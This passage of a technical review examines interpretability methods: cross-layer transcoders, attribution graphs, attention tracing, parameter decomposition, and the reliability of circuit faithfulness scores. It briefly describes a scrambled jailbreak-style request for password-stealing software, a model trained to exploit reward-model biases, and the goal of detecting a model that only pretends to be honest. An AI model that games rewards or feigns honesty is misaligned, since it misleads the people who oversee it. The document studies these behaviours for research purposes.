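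These errors apply when the CLT reads the original model's residual stream. Once it replaces the MLPs, each layer reads a stream that already contains errors from earlier layers, and the CLT was not trained on such inputs. On the 18-layer model, this changed the most likely next token on half of the test prompts, though the prompts were fairly hard.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* therefore separates reconstruction, which is how closely the transcoder matches the MLP outputs, from replacement, which is how closely the whole substitute model matches the original's predictions. The replacement score of an attribution graph (the share of influence that starts at the prompt's tokens) belongs with reconstruction, despite its name. The completeness score instead looks at the direct inputs of each node:

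completeness = Σₜ influence(t) × explained(t) / Σₜ influence(t)

Here explained(t) is the share of node t's input that comes from features or tokens, and the sums run over the features and the output. In the earlier four-node example, the feature has an influence of 0.8 and gets 75% of its input from the token. The output, whose influence is set to 1, gets 80% of its input from the feature. Completeness is (0.8 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.8) / 1.8 = 0.78, while the replacement score is 0.60.

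The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because unexplained input accumulates along a path. If features explain 80% of the input at every step, a two-step path keeps 64% and a four-step path keeps 41%. This may account for most of the CLT's lead over per-layer transcoders on the "telephone" prompt. The CLT's replacement score there was 0.61, against 0.37 for per-layer transcoders, but their completeness scores were 0.80 and 0.78. Average path lengths on the Copenhagen prompt were 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the replacement scores. This is only a rough check because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that the CLT's lead comes mainly from shorter paths and that it explains only slightly more of the input at each step.

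The replacement score also depends on the number of active features. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four transcoder architectures on the same 100 prompts, and the one with the worst reconstruction error had the second-best replacement score. It kept 452 features active per token, compared with 360 for the best-scoring architecture, so there were more paths for influence to flow through.

Pruning lowers both scores, since removed nodes count as errors. The simplified diagrams that most readers see contain even less than the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues left out parts that the model needs but they found boring, such as features for "this is a math problem", and they deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain. Marks and colleagues did measure this for circuits built from sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. The circuits small enough to interpret had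 a faithfulness of 0.21, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

### Equal outputs, different mechanisms

A transcoder with no reconstruction error could still work differently from the MLPs it replaces. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list. A transcoder is mechanistically faithful if it also computes its outputs the same way the MLPs do. Swapping two entries halfway through a sort can reveal differences between two sorting programs, and researchers test transcoders similarly, by perturbing the computation.

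The error terms guarantee that the final outputs match, so comparing them would not help. Ameisen and colleagues first removed single features from the original model, which gave the rank correlation of 0.72 between influence and measured effect. A researcher who follows the strongest links will therefore usually find real effects. But this correlation compares only the order of the effects and ignores whether they were positive or negative. As in the addition experiments, some of the agreement is built into the method.

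In a second, more demanding test, the researchers disturbed the residual stream at one token in both the original and the local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes layer by layer. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal size at that angle would give the same error, since 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4. Over further layers, the directions gradually drifted apart, while the sizes soon became only weakly related. Larger dictionaries made the errors in size worse and seemed to make the errors in direction slightly worse too.

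Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. In the original model, a disturbance that makes the residual stream larger also increases the number that the next layer divides by, which damps the disturbance. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the stored number. The effect of dictionary size is more worrying, because the same large dictionaries had the lowest reconstruction error. Training a CLT to imitate outputs more closely evidently doesn't make it respond to changes more like the model does.

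Most interventions in the case studies did what the graph predicted, which seems at odds with these results, but the interventions were coarse. The researchers usually changed a whole group of features, tried several layers, and reported the layer with the largest effect. They often had to push features to negative values, because setting them to zero changed too little. In a graph for the acronym "DAG", reversing a feature for "say A as the second letter" hardly affected the answer, and they needed five times that strength to see an effect. A graph that passes such tests is right about roughly which groups of features matter and in which direction.

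CLTs can also be unfaithful because a single feature can write to several layers. Suppose one MLP layer turns A into B and the next turns B into C. A faithful CLT would use two features. But a single feature that reads A can write B to the first layer's output and C to the second's, which reproduces both layers with half as many active features. The training penalty on active features favours this shortcut, and the graph then shows A leading straight to C. Removing B from the original model would make C disappear, but according to the graph, C would stay.

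*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replacing a multi-step computation with a shortcut in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. The evidence from real language models is preliminary, but per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. If shortcuts are common, CLTs' higher replacement scores come partly from leaving out steps that the model takes.

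### Why the model looked there

Attribution graphs take the model's attention patterns on the prompt as given and don't explain them. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts where this makes the graph essentially useless. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally", which is obvious from the prompt. It doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had already explained this kind of copying in small models in 2021, so on this prompt the newer method explains less than earlier work did.

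A multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended gave a similar result. Haiku correctly answered "B", and the graph traced this to the letter B in the list of options. The graph did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Working by hand, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on correct answers, but the rest of their explanation was conjecture.

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added attention to the graphs. Before the softmax, a head's score for attending from position i to position j is

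score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j)

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. An SAE splits each residual stream x into features plus an error. Multiplying this out gives one term for each pair of features, f at position i and g at position j:

(activation of f) × (activation of g) × (vector of f)ᵀ W_QK (vector of g)

The largest terms show which feature pairs contributed most to the head's attention score. With 200 active features at each position, a single head has 40,000 feature pairs for a single pair of tokens.

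Researchers also need to know which attention heads carry each edge. An edge between features ten layers apart can pass through one of 12 heads at each layer or skip the layer, which gives 13¹⁰, or about 140 billion, possible routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing SAE features at every layer, so that no edge crosses more than one attention layer. But their method gives up transcoders, so the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear and depend on gradients that may hold only for the prompt being studied. Two alternatives that kept a transcoder-like design produced larger errors.

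The new graphs explained the "Aunt Sally" prompt. Early heads match first-name features on "Sally" with title features on "Aunt", and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. On the second "Aunt", later heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature in these heads' input, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical aunt names. They had to intervene on 3 to 10% of the heads, partly because other heads took over, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do.

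For the multiple-choice question, researchers confirmed that attention heads attend to "correct answer" features, and that moving these features to another option changes the model's answer. But they couldn't determine how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs to those features.

They also found a mechanism they had not expected. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and another set does if it doesn't. Haiku doesn't seem to recall the colour first and then compare it. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the heads' input was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check whether 18 + 5 is 23. This finding is a better argument for the repair than the "Sally" result, because researchers already had a good idea of how a model repeats a name.

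The repair explains a head's scores but not the competition between positions. A head may attend to one token because the others scored low, and finding these inhibitory effects still takes manual inspection. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Anthropic paper, describes an interactive tool for researchers who investigate attention heads, so people evidently still do much of this work.

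Other groups have tried to simplify attention itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. Covering 90% of an edge's attribution then took 16.1 times fewer position pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five heads carried what more than forty had carried before, and computing a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, the graph explains the retrained model, so a developer who wanted to use the graph would have to release that model in place of the original.

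*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with sparse units called Lorsa heads, and MLP layers with sparse units called transcoders. In a two-layer model, the resulting graph showed the whole copying circuit, but the model was too small to have more interesting behaviours.

### Error nodes and silent features

Error nodes stop a trace wherever they carry most of the influence. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled letters and random capitals. Haiku refused. The graph contained features related to refusal just before the answer, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't tell what had activated those features. The CLT had seen little text like this in training. Safety teams most want to understand attempts to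 trick a model, but these often look unusual, so graphs may be least informative about them.

A graph also omits every inactive feature, though a model can give an answer because a feature is off. Haiku has "can't answer" features, which are suppressed by features for familiar names. It answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph shows neither those features nor their suppression.

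Ameisen and colleagues found this suppression mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and an invented Michael Batkin and looking at features active for at least one of them. A researcher has to suspect the suppression and think of the second prompt, so the method still needs much of the judgement that goes into choosing a corrupted prompt for patching. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that would switch on if a single other feature were removed, but they give no results. Using the weights between features instead of a single graph also misses this kind of suppression, because researchers filter out meaningless weights by looking for features that are active together, and a feature that always suppresses another is never active with it.

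### Features that are too specific

As a dictionary grows, it tends to replace a general feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the prompts, and features from larger CLTs covered fewer.

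Splitting can also make general features miss cases they would otherwise cover. A feature for American cities may not activate on New York and Los Angeles because each has its own feature, so the label "American cities" is wrong for two of the most obvious examples. This makes it hard to tell whether the model uses the same mechanism on two prompts, because their graphs may have no features in common even when it does.

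When a decomposition splits features too finely, researchers usually group similar ones by hand. Proposed alternatives include dictionaries with several levels of generality, and mixtures of linear transforms, in which each unit is a small linear map that can handle a range of related inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* presents these mixtures as a solution to overly fine decompositions.

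### Decomposing the weights

A different approach avoids training a substitute for the MLPs. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the model's own weights into parts. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ. Each piece reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output.
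2. Train a second network to give every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token.
3. Multiply each piece by a number between its g and 1, and penalise any change in the model's predictions. Some of these numbers are random, and an adversary picks others to do as much damage as possible.
4. Add penalties that keep the number of important pieces small.

A piece with g = 1 always stays on, while a piece with g = 0 must be harmless whether it is on, off or anywhere between, in any combination with other such pieces. Suppose training split one general mechanism into a thousand specialised copies and marked only one as important on each input. Step 3 would also switch on many of the other copies, which would distort the output, so the splitting that helps a transcoder would increase the error here.

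Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces in total, and an average of 205 were important at each token. To test for splitting, they trained versions with between half and four times as much room for pieces. By a stricter count, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used almost every feature they had room for.

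VPD also handles attention, which transcoders do not. One piece of a query matrix and one piece of a key matrix make the model attend to recent tokens across several heads at once. Removing that query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query piece had little effect. A search that treats each head as a unit could not have isolated this mechanism.

The decomposed model is less accurate than the original. The last column of the table shows how far into training the original was when it reached the same loss.

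| Pieces in use | Prediction loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With the same number of active units, VPD still raised the loss less than transcoders did. But VPD trains on the model's final predictions, while transcoders normally train on each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched the training goals, VPD no longer had a clear advantage, though it did better on tests it had not been trained for.

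The central claim, that unimportant pieces don't matter in any combination, holds only against a weak adversary. After the adversary had searched for the most damaging combination for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, and the predictions were unrelated to the original's. For closing an angle bracket in "< u , v >", a graph of 14 pieces gave the right prediction with everything else switched off, but failed completely against the adversary. For predicting the closing bracket right after "u", a graph pruned to withstand the adversary had 162 pieces. The 14-piece graph would make a much better diagram, but it omits most of what the model needs.

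These are still attribution graphs, which show how strongly one piece influences another, but nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. The model is also tiny by current standards. Parameter decomposition looks like a promising way to address feature splitting and attention spread over several heads, but so far there is no evidence that it works on a model with billions of parameters.

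### Model size or dictionary size?

Haiku's reconstruction error is almost twice that of the 18-layer model. The method may get worse as models grow, or Haiku's dictionary may have been too small. Within each model, the error fell as Ameisen and colleagues increased the dictionary from 300,000 features to 10 million or 30 million, so dictionary size (or the longer training that came with it) does affect the error.

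The comparison between the two models is much harder to interpret. Haiku's CLT had a higher error than the other model's, even though it had three times as many features, about five times as much training text and more than twice as many active features per token. This is consistent with a more capable model needing far more features, but the two CLTs also differed in sparsity penalty and type of training text, and two models are too few to show a trend.

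Replacement scores from different groups can't be compared directly because the prompts and models differ. Draye and colleagues reported scores of about 0.8 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, the latter with about a million features. The 18-layer model's "telephone" graph scored lower, at 0.61, with about ten times as many features.

To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train CLTs of several sizes on models of several sizes from one family, using the same text and the same number of active features. If the error kept falling towards the same low level for every model as the CLTs grew, the problem would be CLT size. If it levelled off higher for larger models, the problem would be the method.

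Even the first result would not make larger dictionaries a full solution. They can't explain frozen attention, and in Anthropic's tests they produced narrower features and worse predictions of how large a disturbance becomes several layers later. Anthropic could probably get Haiku's error below 21.7% by using more features, but its researchers would have more of them to group by hand.

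## Whether a circuit that passes its tests is the right one

Anthropic's larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction errors, but their responses to disturbances were no closer to the original model's. Faithfulness, the main score for circuits, has a similar problem. When Wang and colleagues found a circuit that kept 87% of the behaviour, they could question the score and look for what was missing. A search program has only the score to go by, so replacing the researcher requires a score that is reliably highest for the right circuit.

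### The faithfulness score

Let m be a metric such as the logit difference, averaged over many prompts. Write m(M) for the intact model, m(C) for the circuit with everything outside it patched, and m(∅) for the model with everything patched. Faithfulness is then

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

On this scale, 1 is the intact model's level and 0 is its level on corrupted prompts. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses this form, as do Seth and colleagues. Wang and colleagues' 87% is the simpler ratio m(C)/m(M), which leaves out the corrupted-prompt baseline.

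Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the intact model, −0.5 with everything patched and 3.1 for a circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is (3.1 + 0.5) / (4.0 + 0.5) = 0.80. A second circuit, which omits the heads that push against the right answer, might reach 4.9 and score 5.4 / 4.5 = 1.20. Both circuits differ from the intact model by 0.9, but a search that maximises faithfulness will pick the second.

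A circuit also scores higher on logit difference when it is right where the model is wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore compares the circuit's choice among the candidate answers with the model's, even when the model answers incorrectly.

The score also depends on the order of averaging. For example, if the model has a logit difference of 4.0 on one prompt and the circuit has 3.0, the simpler ratio is 75%. If the model has 0.1 on a second prompt and the circuit has 1.0, the ratio is 1,000%. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives 2.0 / 2.05 = 98%, while averaging the two percentages gives 538%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. When Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, averaged the percentages instead, the indirect-object (IOI) circuit scored much higher, and a few prompts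 had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes such extremes to division by a very small number and doesn't regard them as major defects in the circuit. This can't explain all of the variation, though. Miller and colleagues found that scores for even the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points. A circuit that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others can still have a good average score.

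### How the patch changes the task

Miller and colleagues list six choices behind any faithfulness score: how finely to divide the model; whether to patch nodes, edges or whole paths; which values to insert; at which token positions; whether to destroy or restore the signal; and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

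They then re-tested the IOI circuit and changed these choices, along with some details of the data:

- Patching edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially.
- Inserting values from a single corrupted prompt instead of an average lowered it, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Patching at every token position, not just those outside the circuit, lowered it.
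- Using more prompts to compute the average raised it.
- Prompts that mention the repeated name first scored higher than those that mention it second.

Some combinations gave scores below 0% or above 100%. Patching edges at specific positions, which matches Wang and colleagues' claim most closely, gave a median score well above 100%. If Wang and colleagues had used another method, they might have included different heads.

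The same study explains why ACDC recovered the circuits of two compiled transformers perfectly when it patched with zeros but not when it patched with values from corrupted prompts. One of these transformers computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. To do this, an attention head needs each token's position, which it receives through one edge. Positions are the same in every prompt, so patching the edge with values from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. Patching with zeros erases the positions, which makes the edge seem essential. Conmy and colleagues had compared ACDC's results with reference circuits built for zero patching. When Miller and colleagues used reference circuits that matched the type of patch, all three search methods they tested recovered both circuits perfectly.

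Someone has to choose between patching with zeros and patching with averages over similar prompts, because the right patch depends on what they want the circuit to explain. Zeros also remove whatever makes GPT-2 Small output a name at all, so the circuit has to include that mechanism. Averages leave it running and isolate the choice between names.

The choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, so Seth and colleagues' CircuitKIT toolkit reports six diagnostics instead of one score. They include tests of whether the search finds a similar circuit on a fresh sample of prompts, and whether the circuit beats random ones of the same size. This makes flaws harder to miss, but when the diagnostics conflict, a person has to decide which ones matter.

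### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A score that shifts with the method could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on circuits from ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Edge-SP, which learns a mask over edges. They ran each method 30 times on each of 14 tasks, four with trained language models and ten with small models built to contain a known computation. Within each task, every circuit was the same size as an existing reference circuit, so none could score higher just by being larger.

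They measured faithfulness by each circuit's KL divergence from the intact model on 100 validation prompts, with lower divergence meaning higher faithfulness. They then counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, mistakes included, on 100 other prompts. On Greater-Than, they counted valid answers instead. In this second test, they always patched everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts. The circuit with the lower count is the worse of the pair, and the faithfulness score misranks the pair if it rates that circuit as more faithful.

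The table gives the share of misranked pairs for the four tasks in trained language models. The brackets show how many percentage points of agreement the preferred circuit loses in these pairs. Each column uses a different patch for the faithfulness score.

| Method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
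| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The rates of 13.2% to 24.4% in the first column are less serious than they look, because the average loss is one or two prompts in a hundred. With only 100 test prompts, a new sample might also reverse some of these pairs. The results for zeros are more serious. Anyone who used that score to choose between Edge-SP's circuits would pick the worse one in 43% of pairs and lose almost 12 points of agreement on average in those pairs. Switching to another metric doesn't help much. Over all four methods, with values from other prompts, the misranking rate was 18.0% for the KL divergence, 16.4% for the logit difference and 17.6% for the difference in probabilities.

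Geng and colleagues also found misranking among circuits they made by swapping random components in and out of the reference circuits, so the search methods are not the cause. With zero ablation, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs of these circuits on Greater-Than, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

They suspect that patching distorts the conditions under which the circuit runs. Components inside the circuit still take input from those outside it, and patching changes that input to values they would not normally receive with that prompt. A circuit can therefore score well because it tolerates the wrong inputs. To test this, they took 100 pairs in which the worse circuit had scored higher and restored the intact model's values on some of the cut connections. In 96 pairs, the better circuit then scored higher, on new prompts as well. In 60 pairs, restoring the values at about 5% of the places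 where components receive patched input was enough.

This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to misranking, but the search had up to 50 attempts per pair, which makes success by chance more likely. Restoring values also can't replace a better score, because the restored values may contain information the circuit could not have computed. Geng and colleagues use restoration only for diagnosis.

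Their definition of "worse" also covers only behaviour. A circuit can give the same answer as the model on every prompt and still compute it differently. Circuits found by hand don't always match the model's answers either. The reference circuit for docstrings gave the model's answer on only 34% of the test prompts, and the circuits from three of the four search methods did slightly better on average.

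### Several circuits for one behaviour

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why matching outputs isn't enough to identify the right circuit, using a gate like the one where ACDC found only one of two inputs. Nodes A and B each copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A or only B is perfectly faithful. Preferring smaller circuits makes the problem worse, because it rules out the correct circuit, which has both nodes, and gives no reason to pick one of the other two.

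Researchers can tell which circuit is right by changing one node at a time. If X is 0 and they set B to 1, the output becomes 1, but the circuit with only A predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the result of every such change.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found the same ambiguity by listing and testing all the competing explanations of a network's behaviour. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour with zero error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that faithful circuits for the same task in language models can share few edges.

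Low overlap between two circuits doesn't show whether they are different mechanisms or different descriptions of the same one. Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the statistics of the inputs while keeping the task the same, and found that circuits with different edges carried out the same computation. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits from different but equally defensible analyses and found that they were not interchangeable.

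### One circuit for several mechanisms

Circuit searches average the edge scores over all prompts and return one circuit, which assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't by mixing equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts. An entity-binding prompt states which item is in which box, and the model has to name the item in one of them.

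In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits for addition and entity binding don't work on each other's prompts. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on addition. But the circuit found from a mix of both tasks' prompts scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Its faithfulness scores alone would not have shown that it was two mechanisms joined together.

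Nobody would mix these tasks by accident, but a single task can also hide several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter. For example, some IOI prompts have three people instead of two, and the entity-binding prompts ask about items at different places in the list. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, wherever the model could do the task. Then they ran each circuit on related variants. A transfer failed if the circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than chance would explain. This gave 136 pairs:

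| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

The total suggests that circuits rarely transfer in both directions, but entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, and sequence completion had no failures. One-way transfer is also ambiguous, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain everything the easier variant needs, plus some extra parts. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for separate mechanisms, but even these pairs shared a median of 45% of all the edges in either circuit.

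The proposed remedy is to group the prompts before searching for circuits. The program computes edge scores for each prompt separately, groups prompts with similar score patterns using a standard clustering method, and finds one circuit per group. It separated different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs with no transfer, it mostly put the two variants into different groups. In four of those seven pairs, the circuits from different groups clearly covered different variants, compared with two of the seven when prompts were grouped at random. For the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

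The sorting needs human input too. Within a task, Rai and colleagues set the number of groups by hand, because setting it automatically split the data too finely. Someone then has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common, and there is no established way to assign a new prompt to a group. The method is useful for suggesting that a dataset contains more than one mechanism, but it can't confirm this.

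### Formal tests of a circuit

Faithfulness gives a number without saying how high is high enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced it with three strict statistical tests:

1. Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should each have about an even chance of outscoring the other. The test allows the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
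2. Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the rest of the model should have no information about how well the full model does on a prompt.
3. Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing a useless one. To see how little a useless edge matters, they add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work. The induction circuit comes from a toy transformer.

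| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

Only the circuits that people had built into a model passed all the tests. The two circuits from GPT-2 Small, which researchers often use to grade automated methods, passed none. Both also contain unnecessary edges, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and 50% from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. ACDC's low recall on Greater-Than is therefore less concerning, because some of the edges it missed may have been unnecessary.

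A circuit can fail the equivalence test by doing slightly worse than the model on every prompt, so a failure is not always serious. A circuit can also pass despite scoring far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant difference, which is more likely with fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss a real difference.

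They also ran more lenient tests that compare a circuit with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model, so they capture something real. But when the researchers patched with corrupted values, knocking out the entire model did less damage on these two tasks than knocking out the circuit. A large effect from removing a circuit is therefore weak evidence on its own that the circuit is the right one.

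None of these tests checks the explanation of what the parts do. Causal scrubbing, a method that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which internal values can be exchanged without affecting the behaviour:

1. State which components matter and what information each one carries.
2. Replace each component's value with its value on another prompt that agrees on this information. For components that supposedly don't matter, use any prompt.
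3. Check how much of the model's performance survives.

If a head in the IOI circuit carries only the position of the repeated name, then replacing its output with its output from any other prompt that has the repeated name in the same position should not hurt performance. If performance drops, the head carries something else too, or the rest of the explanation is wrong. Redwood Research applied this method, called causal scrubbing, to induction in a small language model and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance.

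Causal scrubbing is difficult to apply to larger models because it treats each path from input to output separately. In every layer of GPT-2 Small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it, which gives 13 × 2 = 26 options. Over 12 layers, that makes 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths. An explanation may involve far fewer, but Miller and colleagues say the approach is often intractable and left it out of their experiments. Causal scrubbing also requires an explanation to test, so it comes after the interpretive work instead of replacing it.

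### A score of zero

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, claims that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures researchers can devise. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, gives causal scrubbing as an example of such a test but reports no scores. His claim is plausible because the standard circuits already fail weaker tests.

Gao argues that interpretability can still advance toward full understanding by passing gradually stricter tests, because a field makes progress when its measures leave plenty of room for improvement. He cites his team's work on models trained to have few connections, where about half a dozen attention channels and neurons explain behaviours roughly as complex as IOI. The IOI circuit, by comparison, has 1,664 attention channels (26 heads with 64 channels each). The new circuits also pass a somewhat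 stricter test, in which everything outside them takes its average value over the whole training distribution instead of over similar prompts. But these are new models built to be interpretable, and Gao only guesses that the approach will extend to existing ones.

He thinks the effort is worthwhile because, with a real understanding, researchers could distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is only pretending to be. He also expects such knowledge to remain useful for future models that work differently from today's. One obstacle he sees is that researchers have little reason to use a stricter test, because it makes their results look less impressive.

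A commenter on Gao's post objects that full understanding is unattainable because a person can't hold in mind all the detail a model has learned about the world. To be certain of even one answer, a person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter adds that backup heads and heads that work against the answer make even approximate arguments hard in practice, which fairly describes what happened with IOI. The objection is a reason not to expect a perfect score, but it doesn't justify stopping at the weak tests in use today.

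### Circuits as hypotheses

A more modest defence of automated discovery is that a circuit is a hypothesis, so a score doesn't have to prove it right. Researchers test it by changing the model and checking whether the predicted effect follows. Rai and colleagues describe their groups of prompts in these terms, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition graph this way by suppressing features. The two-node example supports this view, since setting B to 1 reveals what no comparison of outputs could. A hypothesis can also be useful when it is incomplete. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the company's team has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now measures its progress on practical tasks.

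This seems the right way to use current circuits, but it leaves much of the work to people. Once a circuit has been found, somebody still has to think of a rival explanation and an intervention whose result would differ between the two. A program could try every intervention on a circuit with two nodes, but a thousand edges give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets to cut, so choosing an experiment depends on having an idea of what the circuit might be doing.

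The standard automated checks are helpful but limited. *MechRL* acknowledges that a high faithfulness score may show only that the trained policy has learned to exploit its reward. It therefore checks whether removing the circuit destroys the behaviour and whether random circuits of the same size fail. The circuit that mixed addition with entity binding would probably pass both checks. The third check is whether the circuit contains the components that people had already found, so it can't be used for a behaviour nobody has analysed by hand.

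## The human work before and after a graph is produced

When nobody has analysed a behaviour by hand, there is no known circuit to compare a result with, so a researcher has to judge the result in other ways. The researcher makes decisions before any program runs and long after it has returned a graph. One example from Ameisen and colleagues involves most of these decisions. They wanted to know how their 18-layer research model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

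### Choosing a behaviour and a token

An attribution graph explains one output token, so the researcher has to find a behaviour that appears in a single token. Acronyms often don't qualify, because a model may write them as several tokens. This prompt already includes the first letter, and the other three form one token. The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym.

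Researchers have to trim longer behaviours more before tracing them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. When asked for a poem, the model added a second rhyme about the task roughly 85% of the time. The team traced only the word "And", which opened this second rhyme. That word is a sensible place to look for the decision to add a rhyme, but its graph does not explain anything the model wrote after it.

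Researchers also choose how to word the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues put "calc:" before their addition problems because the 18-layer model did much better with it.

### Writing prompt pairs

Patching and most gradient methods also need a corrupted version of each prompt. Seth and colleagues call building well-formed prompt pairs "the practical bottleneck" for anyone who starts from their own data, and say it has largely limited circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

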